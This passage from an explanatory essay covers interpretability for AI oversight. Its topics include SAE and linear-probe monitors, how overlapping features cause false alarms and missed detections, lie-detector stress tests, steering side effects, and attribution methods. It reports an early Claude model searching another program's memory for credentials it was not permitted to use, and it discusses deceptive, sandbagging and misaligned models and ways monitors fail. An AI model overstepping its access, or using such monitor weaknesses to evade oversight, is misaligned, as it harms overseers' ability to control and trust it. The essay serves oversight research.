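A probe that used the best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the final test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The gap arose partly because the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the final test than one trained on the activations themselves, although the difference was only 0.002 on familiar prompts.

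An overseer may not have to undo all the overlap between features, because a linear probe can reduce the resulting error without separating them. If another feature disturbs the probe's readings of the training examples, training tilts the probe's direction to compensate. The best linear reader of the pentagon reduces its error in the same way, without any feature getting its own dimension. But the probe can compensate only for interference that occurs in its training examples, so another kind could still mislead it.

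Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAEs lost. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. The SAEs may have missed some of those concepts, or learned the accidental differences as readily as the real ones. A commenter argued that the test was unfair because it took a concept people had defined and looked for it in the model. The model's own concept might differ slightly, and an SAE that captured it exactly would still lose. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, but a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector for harm as people define it.

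The SAEs did help find flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody expected, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a labelled dataset. It therefore cut back its work on SAEs.

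### Whether the result has held up

Two other studies also give little reason to prefer SAEs for detecting a known target with labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found no consistent advantage for SAEs, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. They could also spot flaws in datasets without an SAE. Apollo Research tried several kinds of probe for deception on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an ordinary linear method again did best, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

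Some studies do report an advantage for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, attributes the conflicting results to differences in classifiers, baselines and how each study combined readings across tokens. In Kantamneni and colleagues' work, for instance, SAEs looked better when they could draw on the whole prompt, but the advantage shrank once ordinary probes could too. Good results from an SAE are also weak evidence that it has found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs still detected concepts well when researchers set core parts of them at random and left those parts untrained.

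The DeepMind experiment was based on the idea that choosing interpretable directions helps a probe generalise, and that idea has held up better than SAEs have. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They began with the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. A language model looked at examples of each direction and judged whether it would carry over to new situations, and the researchers kept the 19 it rated highest. On reports about insider trading, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The study covers one small model and one training set, but it suggests that some separation can help a targeted search even if a complete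 dictionary does not.

### When the stand-in misleads

The linear probe's lead over SAEs has held up better than its near-perfect score. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that classified over 98% of familiar prompts correctly. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the same probes caught fewer than half, and in some cases almost none. When the researchers changed requests such as "How to make a bomb" into harmless ones such as "How to make a bread", the probes still classed most of them as harmful, because they had learned the form of the request.

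The DeepMind probe was trained on harmless disguises and cleaned-up data, which may explain much of the difference. The metrics also differ. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but not whether a fixed alarm threshold still works on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 57% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 19% at a 1% rate.

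DeepMind ran into similar trouble when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that a plain linear probe that averaged its readings over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70% of known jailbreaks. It missed the hidden attacks because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. A probe that took the highest reading from short stretches of text missed 3% of the long attacks and 2% of the jailbreaks, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

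These failures illustrate the objection that a method can do well on a proxy task without serving the goal. The DeepMind team raises this objection itself, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep attacking its own tests, try other kinds of data, and replace any proxy task that stops tracking the goal. It also points out that SAE research previously used a worse proxy. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and colleagues, likewise warns that lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful.

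The answer is convincing for misuse, where a company can compare its tests with real traffic and improve the probe, as DeepMind did. It is less convincing for scheming by future systems, because nobody has examples to compare the tests with. A commenter on the team's statement gave the example of prefilling, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer (such as "My secret plan is") and lets the model continue. Prefilling works well on current models, but the commenter expects it to fail on models smart enough to notice it. The commenter would therefore rather train today's models to have the awkward properties expected of future ones. The team accepts this for testing one narrow property, but otherwise prefers to study behaviour that real models already show, because a model trained this way may have quirks of its own.

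### Work that explains but does not win

Proxy tasks also affect which research continues. A simple method that doesn't look inside the model can often do a proxy task just as well with less effort. If researchers drop whatever fails to beat the simple method, they may drop work that was helping to explain the model.

The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. If a researcher claims that a single direction controls refusal, then removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone can check. Researchers can also try to identify a hidden goal that others have trained a model to pursue. The team also allows research driven by curiosity, as long as researchers stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that confirms what they found. It mentions that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely and uses objective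 tasks mainly as a final check.

This answers the objection when an explanation already yields a prediction, but not when a long project may produce nothing testable on a useful model for years. The team also holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the results may not carry over. Much of the research on separating every feature starts with such models. The team admits that its members disagree about how much basic science to support, and that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. It argues only that the field already does too much undirected research, because researchers enjoy it.

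### Dangers nobody has named

A search that starts from known dangers will mostly miss unknown ones. To find those, the DeepMind team does not rely on probes but still sees a use for SAEs, because it regards tools that turn up unexpected things as one of the strengths of interpretability. In one project it supervised, researchers studying hallucinations found latents that seemed to mark whether the model had any information about a person or thing in the text. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers instead of responding that it did not know.

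*Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) uses the same distinction to explain the conflicting results on SAEs. SAEs have done badly at detecting a concept, steering towards it and making a model forget it, all of which require someone to name the concept first. They have done better when the task is to find an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe cannot do this, because someone has to choose its target.

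An overseer may also have no examples of the dangerous behaviour to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. For one such method, using SAE latents instead of raw activations raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. This is an exception to the DeepMind result, though 0.806 would be poor for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

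A commenter on Smith and colleagues' comparison thinks that unknown dangers account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that more of it lies in dangers people can name but cannot isolate with data. For example, a model might say what it believes is true or what it thinks the user believes. If these coincide in every example that people can label, a probe cannot learn the difference, but an analyst who could see the two mechanisms separately might still tell them apart. Another commenter doubts that this would happen often if developers put serious effort into the data. In a demonstration, the first commenter used interpretability to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. This required no labelled examples of gender, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

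None of these replies restores the guarantee that a complete list of features was supposed to give. Critics ask whether the team is just giving up. The team answers that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it thinks AGI can go well without that.

### Leaving the separation to a trained system

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), questions whether people need to separate features. He thinks the pragmatic approach pays too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler parts, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and may be impossible. He proposes training an AI assistant to do the interpreting, using a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting how the model will behave or which neurons to remove to switch a behaviour off. The assistant could then use overlapping features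 in whatever way worked, without anyone separating them first.

Steinhardt and his collaborators built a system of this kind, the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder must predict the model's output from that list alone. The researchers trained the system first on large amounts of web text and then to answer users' questions. Because the list is short, a person can inspect everything the decoder was given. Steinhardt thinks the real reason to want sparse features is that people can read them, whether or not they solve superposition. Logical formulas might work even better than lists, because they can express how concepts combine.

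Steinhardt expects that, with enough data and a large enough assistant, the assistant would come to understand the model completely. The training task gives some reason to doubt this, because predicting ordinary text rewards the assistant for learning whatever matters to ordinary outputs. A feature that recognised a secret phrase on one token in ten million would add almost nothing to the assistant's score, so the assistant might never learn to report it. Training it on questions about sabotage could help, but someone would have to think of asking them. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for making testable claims, which would give overseers a way to catch wrong answers about the behaviours they do ask about.

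## Which overlaps mislead a monitor or an intervention

Both sides of the dispute accept that features overlap, but they disagree about how many of the overlaps matter. If only a few do, an overseer can find those and ignore the rest, as pragmatic researchers hope. Judging this requires tracing how an overlap in the model's activations affects a monitor's alarms or the results of an edit.

### Signal, interference and residual

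Suppose a monitor watches for feature i by taking the inner product of the activations with some direction v. Shi and colleagues split its reading into three parts:

reading = (v · wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (v · wⱼ) fⱼ + v · ξ

The first part is the signal and the second is the interference. In the third, ξ is the residual, everything in the activations that the list of features leaves out. The residual can be large. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the latents accounted for about 78% of the variance in the activations.

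The overlaps in the formula are between the monitor's direction, v, and the features' directions. They equal the overlaps among the features only if the analyst sets v to wᵢ, so a better choice of v can reduce interference without changing the model.

How much harm one overlap does depends on its size, how often and how strongly the other feature is active, and how the reading is then used. A monitor compares the reading with a threshold, whereas a later layer of the model may clip it with a ReLU or combine it with other features.

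### Ten true cases in a million

A monitor might measure the model's activations along the direction for "the model is deceiving the user" and raise an alarm when the result is above 0.5. In this example, each feature has strength 1 when active, and the model deceives the user on 10 of every million inputs.

| What is active | Overlap with "deceiving" | Inputs per million | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
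| Deceiving | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | Correct alarm |
| Reading about deception | 0.6 | 10,000 | 0.6 | False alarm |
| French text | 0.1 | 200,000 | 0.1 | No alarm |
| Deceiving, plus a feature that overlaps negatively | −0.6 | Some of the 10 | 0.4 | Missed case |

The monitor raises 10,000 false alarms for at most 10 correct ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is at most about 0.1%. French text alone never triggers an alarm, although it is twenty times as common as text about deception.

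The monitor's mean squared error would not show this difference. Reading about deception contributes 0.6² × 0.01 = 0.0036 to that error, and French text contributes 0.1² × 0.2 = 0.002. These amounts are close, but reading about deception causes 10,000 false alarms and French text causes none.

Small overlaps can matter in combination. If the analyst raises the threshold to 0.65, "reading about deception" no longer triggers an alarm by itself, but a French text about deception still does, because it produces a reading of 0.7. If the two features are independent, that happens 2,000 times in a million. A threshold of 0.8 removes these alarms too, as long as every feature has strength 1. But a long report on fraud might activate "reading about deception" at strength 1.5, which gives a reading of 0.9, above the threshold.

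Tilting the monitor's direction, v, works better. Subtracting 0.6 times the direction for reading about deception from v completely removes that feature's effect on the monitor's output. It also reduces the signal from 1 to 0.64. Scaling the signal back to 1 makes the new direction 1.25 times as long as the original v, so random interference and noise in the residual contribute a quarter more to the output. A probe learns roughly this adjustment if its training data include both features.

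The adjustment removes 10,000 false alarms by separating one pair of features, which is how pragmatic researchers hope to proceed. But the analyst had to know about the pair or have examples of it, and may not know about or have examples of the feature that overlaps by −0.6.

False alarms of this kind occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor built on SAE latents for concepts such as deception. The monitor flagged a training transcript if a latent's highest activation on it reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Another Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline discarded groups in which the monitored model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

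This second step might still have been necessary even if the overlapping features had been separated. A latent that responds to text about manipulation may be tracking the topic correctly, and the mistake is then to treat it as a detector for the act. Detecting the act more cleanly requires the model to represent manipulating someone differently from reading about manipulation.

### When small overlaps add up

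Most pairs of features probably overlap far less than 0.6. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√m in size, which is 0.01 when m is 10,000. These overlaps are negative as often as positive, so their effects partly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of active features. A hundred other active features of strength 1 add noise of about 0.1, and 2,500 add about 0.5.

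If the total follows a bell curve, noise alone pushes the reading above 0.5 on fewer than one input in a million when 100 other features are active, about 6,000 in a million when 400 are, and about 160,000 in a million when 2,500 are. Accidental overlaps are therefore a minor problem for a monitor as long as few features are active at once, which supports the view that overseers can ignore most of them.

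It is uncertain how many features a language model has active at once. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's SAEs use about 65 to 70 latents at a time, but they fixed that number in advance. In a model 4,096 dimensions wide, 64 active features with random overlaps would add noise of about 0.125, which is tolerable.

The square-root rule describes typical combinations. If the overlaps of 100 active features all had the same sign, they would add up to 1 instead of 0.1, enough to cause a false alarm or cancel a true signal. Some researchers study whether attackers could exploit overlaps.

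### Why the model's own packing does not protect overseers

In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the features most likely to get their own dimensions were the most "important" ones. Importance here is a number that the researchers choose, and the training objective multiplies a feature's reconstruction error by it. This number need not reflect how harmful it would be to confuse the feature with another, so a model may not keep dangerous features apart from the rest.

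Shi and colleagues describe a simpler model in which one can calculate the best allocation, and that allocation follows the same pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also gives the general rule that frequent or important features tend to get directions with less overlap, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm.

If a feature is either 0 or 1, is on with probability p and has importance I, dropping it adds I × p to the network's average loss. Dropping a feature for French text, with p = 0.2 and I = 1, adds 0.2. A feature for deceiving, which occurs 10 times in a million, would have to be 20,000 times as important to add as much. Its danger to people affects this calculation only if it also affects the training objective. Training might separate deceiving from reading about deception very well if the model's reward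 depended on the difference, but it won't do so just because an overseer needs them separated.

There is some evidence that interference also falls on features that matter little to the objective in a larger network. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. They gradually removed features, 848,000 times in all, and recorded the point in each removal where the reconstruction changed most sharply. These points clustered around one value for features with a large effect on reconstruction error, and around two values for features with a small effect. The researchers suggest that the network shifts interference onto the second group. They inferred this from the shape of the distribution and did not measure the interference itself.

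Which features share neurons can also depend on chance. Longon, Klindt and Khosla's *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares pairs of toy networks with the same design and the same kind of data but different random starting weights. In the largest pair, each network had 32 neurons for 64 features. Both networks represented nearly all of the features but combined them differently. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. This is only indirect evidence about overlap, because the researchers compared neurons, not the angles between features. But it suggests that a list of accidental overlaps found in one model may not apply to the next, even if the developer only repeats the training.

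### Accidental, structural and helpful overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlaps that save space from overlaps that carry meaning. A model might store "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" along similar directions because the two rarely occur together and the context makes clear which is meant. The paper calls this incidental interference, and analysts would like to undo it. The days of the week, by contrast, may share a subspace because the model uses their order. This overlap is structural, and separating the days completely would discard part of what the model has learned.

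Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, where each pair has an inner product of −1/2. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. A list of five separate directions would leave out this grouping, but it can be recovered from the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying a vector by F stretches it by a factor of 3/2 if it lies in the plane and 2 if it lies on the line. Features in subspaces with different factors cannot interfere, so an analyst can see which groups are independent without naming any feature.

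However, an analyst cannot tell from a group's shape alone why its features overlap. Toy networks also arrange unrelated features in triangles and opposite pairs, simply because these arrangements are efficient. To tell whether overlapping features are related, the analyst has to look at what they mean or how they occur together in data.

Accidental overlap between features that rarely occur together does the model little harm, but it can mislead a linear monitor even when only one of them is active. If "marine biology" overlapped with "deceiving" by 0.6, every text about marine biology would raise an alarm. These false alarms would be easy to recognise, and ordinary text would supply plenty of examples for retraining the monitor. Structural overlap is harder to deal with because the confusing inputs resemble the target. Discussing a fraud case has much in common with committing fraud, and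 the model may need to represent what they share.

Overlap can also help the model, as when "December" contributes to the network's reading of "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues show that this can happen when relatively few dimensions capture most of the variation in the data. Their network had to store 10,000 words in far fewer dimensions, and words in real text are correlated strongly enough to meet this condition. Related words can then supply part of one another's readings. In the ideal case, if a word's own direction supplies 40% of its reading, the words that usually appear with it supply the other 60%.

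This arrangement also needs smaller weights. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, storing each word at full strength takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while the shared arrangement needs only 1,000. Developers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Prieto and colleagues found that it pushed their networks towards the shared arrangement. A ReLU still removes some of the harmful interference that remains.

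Helpful overlap depends on correlations in the training data. Prieto and colleagues note that the contributions will not match the signal well on inputs with different correlations. If the word in the example above appeared without its usual companions, its reading would fall from 1 to 0.4. A monitor that relied on such overlap would detect familiar cases of deception but miss one in an unusual setting, which may be the case an overseer most wants to catch.

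### What lie detectors pick up

Lie detectors show how much related concepts can confuse a monitor. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight linear probes from earlier work. Truth tends to go together with other properties in the data used to train such probes, so the researchers built three tests in which the connection ran the other way:

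- For instruction compliance, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.
- For likelihood, the prompt included examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made another wrong answer more likely than a right one.
- For a character's belief, the model played someone who privately believed, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but whom nothing obliged to say so.

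All eight probes failed at least one test. Many also failed when the model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say, even when it suited the character. Some of these failures could be excused if lying were defined by the character's beliefs, but flagging square brackets as dishonest would still be an error.

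The tests do not show whether the model's directions for truth and compliance overlap or whether the probes learned both from data in which the two were correlated. Either way, the formula for the monitor's reading contains a large inner product between the probe's direction and the direction for compliance.

Von Klinski and colleagues found a fix without a full list of features. They trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflicted with the instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than the earlier probes. This is good evidence for the targeted approach, although the researchers first had to suspect that compliance was involved, and the probe may still respond to an untested property.

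The instruction to lie can itself be mistaken for lying. Suppose half of the examples tell the model to be honest and half tell it to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the rate at which a perfect detector of the instruction would agree with a perfect detector of lies:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

If the model lies 10% of the time under the first instruction and 90% under the second, a detector that only distinguishes the instructions will agree with the lie labels 90% of the time, even though it can't tell whether any particular answer is a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on inserted responses that stated no value, so that no response could be a lie under one instruction and not the other. The probes still told the two instructions apart.

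*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but could barely recognise spontaneous deception. This could matter a great deal in use, because a model that deceives on its own initiative has no instruction to deceive in its prompt. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers from the smaller model were spontaneous, and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one, so a detector could miss nearly all the spontaneous cases and still have a good overall score.

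### Side effects of an edit

If an analyst intervenes by adding a times wᵢ to the activations, the reading along any other direction v changes by a × (v · wᵢ), whether or not the feature that v detects was active. In the example above, adding 5 times the direction for deceiving would add 0.5 to a reading along the direction for French. An overlap too small to mislead a monitor can therefore cause problems when the intervention is large.

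Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested whether overlap predicts such side effects. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found the SAE latents most associated with harmful answers and with each of eight languages. To measure overlap, they took five harm latents, found the highest cosine between each one and any of five language latents, and averaged the results. They then removed the harm latents while each model answered harmful requests.

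For Hindi prompts, the overlap was 0.518 in Llama, 0.541 in Qwen and 0.041 in Gemma. After the edit, 76% of answers were fully fluent in Llama, 79% in Qwen and 95% in Gemma, and only Gemma kept writing Hindi about as consistently as before. But Gemma's edit may have done less damage simply because it had less effect overall. It reduced harmful answers only from 11% to 8%, compared with 27% to 8% in Llama and 51% to 20% in Qwen.

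A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing languages within Llama, using a different collection of harmful prompts.

| Language | Overlap | Fall in harmful answers, in percentage points | Fall in the share of lines in the right language | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 7.1 | 0.039 | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 0.325 | 7.2 | 0.105 | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 6.8 | 0.225 | 80.4% |
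| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 6.9 | 0.195 | 80.0% |

The intended effect was almost the same in every language, but the side effects were generally worse where the overlap was larger. The comparison covers only four languages, and English may have had milder side effects for reasons other than overlap, such as the amount of English in the training data.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also varied the overlap while keeping the model and language fixed. In Qwen, they removed latents associated with safe answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm latents with Chinese ones. The chosen latents overlapped with language latents by about 0.46, and the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.61. When they repeated the edit with latents that overlapped by less than 0.04, the share fell by about 0.01. The second edit reduced harmful answers somewhat less, from 19.6% to 17.2% instead of 15.6%.

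Even that difference may exaggerate what the first edit achieved, because the language models that judged the answers were told to count incoherent text as safe, and only 64% of answers were fully fluent after that edit. Less overlap also does not necessarily weaken an edit. In German, strengthening latents associated with safe answers at a layer with an overlap of 0.093 cut harmful answers from 28% to 16%, and 92% of answers remained fully fluent.

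An analyst can calculate these overlaps from the SAE's weights before editing anything. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies the same idea to steering, using a latent's properties to predict how far the effects will spread to other latents. This kind of check requires directions for whatever the overseer wants to preserve, but not a complete list of features.

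Besides overlap, the strength of an intervention can cause side effects. Shi and colleagues describe attempts to erase concepts from image generators by pushing against SAE latents so strongly that between 45% and 100% of the activations had lengths outside the normal range. Between 43% and 61% of the images contained visible faults, compared with 1% or 2% normally. When researchers used the latents from one of these methods only to find the affected parts of an image, and replaced those parts another way, the fault rate fell from 57% to 16%. The latents had found the concept well enough, but pushing along them was a bad way to remove it. In a model of brain recordings, related concepts did cause the side effects, and researchers could not suppress age without also affecting signs of disease.

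A study that Shi and colleagues discuss proposes that training can also act through overlap, so that when fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it strengthens others with similar directions. This might explain why teaching a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. To test the idea, the researchers removed half of a mixed set of secure and insecure examples, choosing those whose features lay closest to toxic ones. Misaligned answers from a small Gemma model fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, but asking a language model to pick out the bad examples worked about as well.

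### A feature that both prompts and prevents an act

Anthropic found a more awkward case in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the necessary credentials. It searched for them in places it was not supposed to, including the memory of another running program. An SAE latent that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

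Steering against the latent reduced the search for credentials, as one would expect, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly towards the latent also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such latents made misbehaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

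Anthropic's explanation is that the latent carries both the idea of the act and an aversion to it. The two could produce this pattern if, for example, one later part of the model adds 1 unit of inclination to act for each unit of the latent's activation, and another subtracts 3 units for each unit of activation above 1. The net inclination is then 0 at an activation of 0, 1 at an activation of 1, and 0 again at 1.5. A model that starts near the peak becomes less likely to act whether the analyst raises or lowers the activation.

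To support the explanation, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with directions for emotions. The ten closest were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of only 0.13. At a width of 10,000, that would be thirteen times the typical random overlap, but each of the three accounts for less than 2% of the latent direction's squared length. The aversion may therefore come mostly from how later layers respond to the feature, which a list of overlaps at one layer would not show.

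The latent could still help detect misbehaviour, since it was active while the misbehaviour occurred, but steering with it is risky. An overseer who tested only strong steering might conclude that the latent prevents dangerous acts and amplify it slightly in everyday use. In some of Anthropic's settings, slight amplification made those acts more likely.

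## Measuring a feature's importance by attribution

A targeted search saves effort only if overseers can tell which features affect the behaviour they are worried about. The unsafe-code latent in Claude Mythos Preview was active while the model misbehaved, but its activation did not show whether it made the misbehaviour more or less likely. Steering or ablating a latent can answer that question, but testing a dictionary of millions one latent at a time is too slow. Researchers therefore use attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a chosen output, to decide which features to test.

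### Four methods, from cheap to expensive

The output has to be a single number, M, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The cheapest method multiplies each feature's activation, fᵢ, by its gradient, gᵢ, which is the rate at which M rises as that activation rises:

attribution of i = fᵢ × gᵢ

If a feature has an activation of 2 and M rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, we estimate that M would fall by 0.6 without the feature. One forward pass through the model computes the activations and one backward pass computes all the gradients, so estimating this for a million features takes little more compute than for ten.

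Attribution patching compares two prompts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. If feature i has the value fᵢ on the first prompt and fᵢ′ on the second, the estimate is the difference between the two values times the gradient on the first prompt:

attribution of i = (fᵢ − fᵢ′) × gᵢ

This takes one more forward pass. Like the cheapest method, it assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two values.

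Integrated gradients drop this assumption. The analyst chooses a baseline b, often zero or the activations on another prompt, and moves from there to the real activations f in small steps, measuring the gradient at each step. The estimate is the distance times the average gradient along the way:

attribution of i = (fᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + t(f − b)) dt

Ten steps cost about ten times as much as one gradient if all the features move together.

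Ablation replaces the feature's value, runs the model again and records the change:

effect of i = M(f) − M(f with fᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Activation patching replaces a feature's value with one from another prompt. It gives the exact effect of that change, which the other three methods approximate, but it takes a forward pass for every feature at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

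They recommend ranking all components by attribution patching, then checking the top of the list by activation patching to remove false positives. To look for important components the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could be.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used this kind of screening at OpenAI on about two million latents. They studied a model that misbehaved more broadly after being trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and calculated how much more each latent contributed to the misaligned one. They measured each latent's activation relative to its average over many prompts instead of relative to zero. They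 then compared steering with the top 100 latents to steering with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a normal one. The first set contained more latents that could shift the model's behaviour.

The highest-ranked latent was associated with provocative, over-the-top language, and steering a well-behaved model towards it increased misalignment by 53%. The same latent ranked highest in a second experiment, on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. So researchers can use an estimate that takes little compute to find latents worth testing, at least when they already have examples of the behaviour.

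### How large the errors are

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the attribution estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) was the seventh most important for predicting which of two people a sentence would name next. Attribution patching estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true size and ranked it 27th, so an analyst who checked only the top 20 would have missed it.

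Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, where small changes have no effect but a large one would. For example, if M = min(1, a) and a = 2, the gradient is zero, yet setting a to 0 lowers M from 1 to 0. The other is cancellation, where a component's effects along different paths offset each other. Suppose a component raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the second effect is overestimated by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

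Both problems have partial fixes. Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention step exactly, since saturation is common there, and repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked at a time to disrupt cancellation. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from another method of tracing an output backwards, which brings the estimates closer to activation patching. Zhang and Wang correct for the way the gradient itself changes. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, the largest part of the error is usually

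½ δᵀHδ

Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score. In one model, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

The correction works much better on some tasks than others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, applying it in five steps reduced the error from 20% to 3.5% on the naming task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. Zhang and Wang also estimate that calculating integrated gradients separately for each head would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for a model this size. Most of their tests concern heads and neurons, so the error rates for SAE latents may differ.

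### When either feature is enough

Better approximations do not help if the quantity they approximate is misleading. Suppose two features each suffice to produce an output:

M = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

The sum is 2, well above the cap, so M is 1 and a small change to either feature does not change M. M stays at 1 if either feature is removed, because the other remains, and falls to 0 only if both are removed.

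| Test | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one and keep the other | 0 | 0 |
| Start with neither and add one | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, raising both together from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients give each feature a score of 0.5 because M rises until both features reach one half and then stays flat, so each feature has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The two scores add up to the whole change in M. The method works only if both features move together. If an analyst raises a from zero while b stays at 1, as in the head-by-head version that Zhang and Wang tested, M is 1 throughout and a scores zero. Their second-order correction does not help, because M has no curvature where it is flat.

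If the output needs both features, as in M = a × b, removing either one reveals its importance, but adding it alone does not. Removing either feature takes M from 1 to 0, while adding just one when both are absent leaves M at 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same comparison with OR and AND gates, and notes that both patterns can occur in real transformers. An analyst who doesn't know which pattern is present has to patch in both directions.

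The first pattern is more worrying for an overseer. If either of two features could make a model conceal a mistake, removing only one would achieve nothing, so a search by removal would rank both at the bottom. Integrated gradients would flag both, but an overseer might take a score of 0.5 to mean that removing one would halve the problem. Testing every pair would reveal the pattern, but two million latents form about two trillion pairs.

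### What looks like repair

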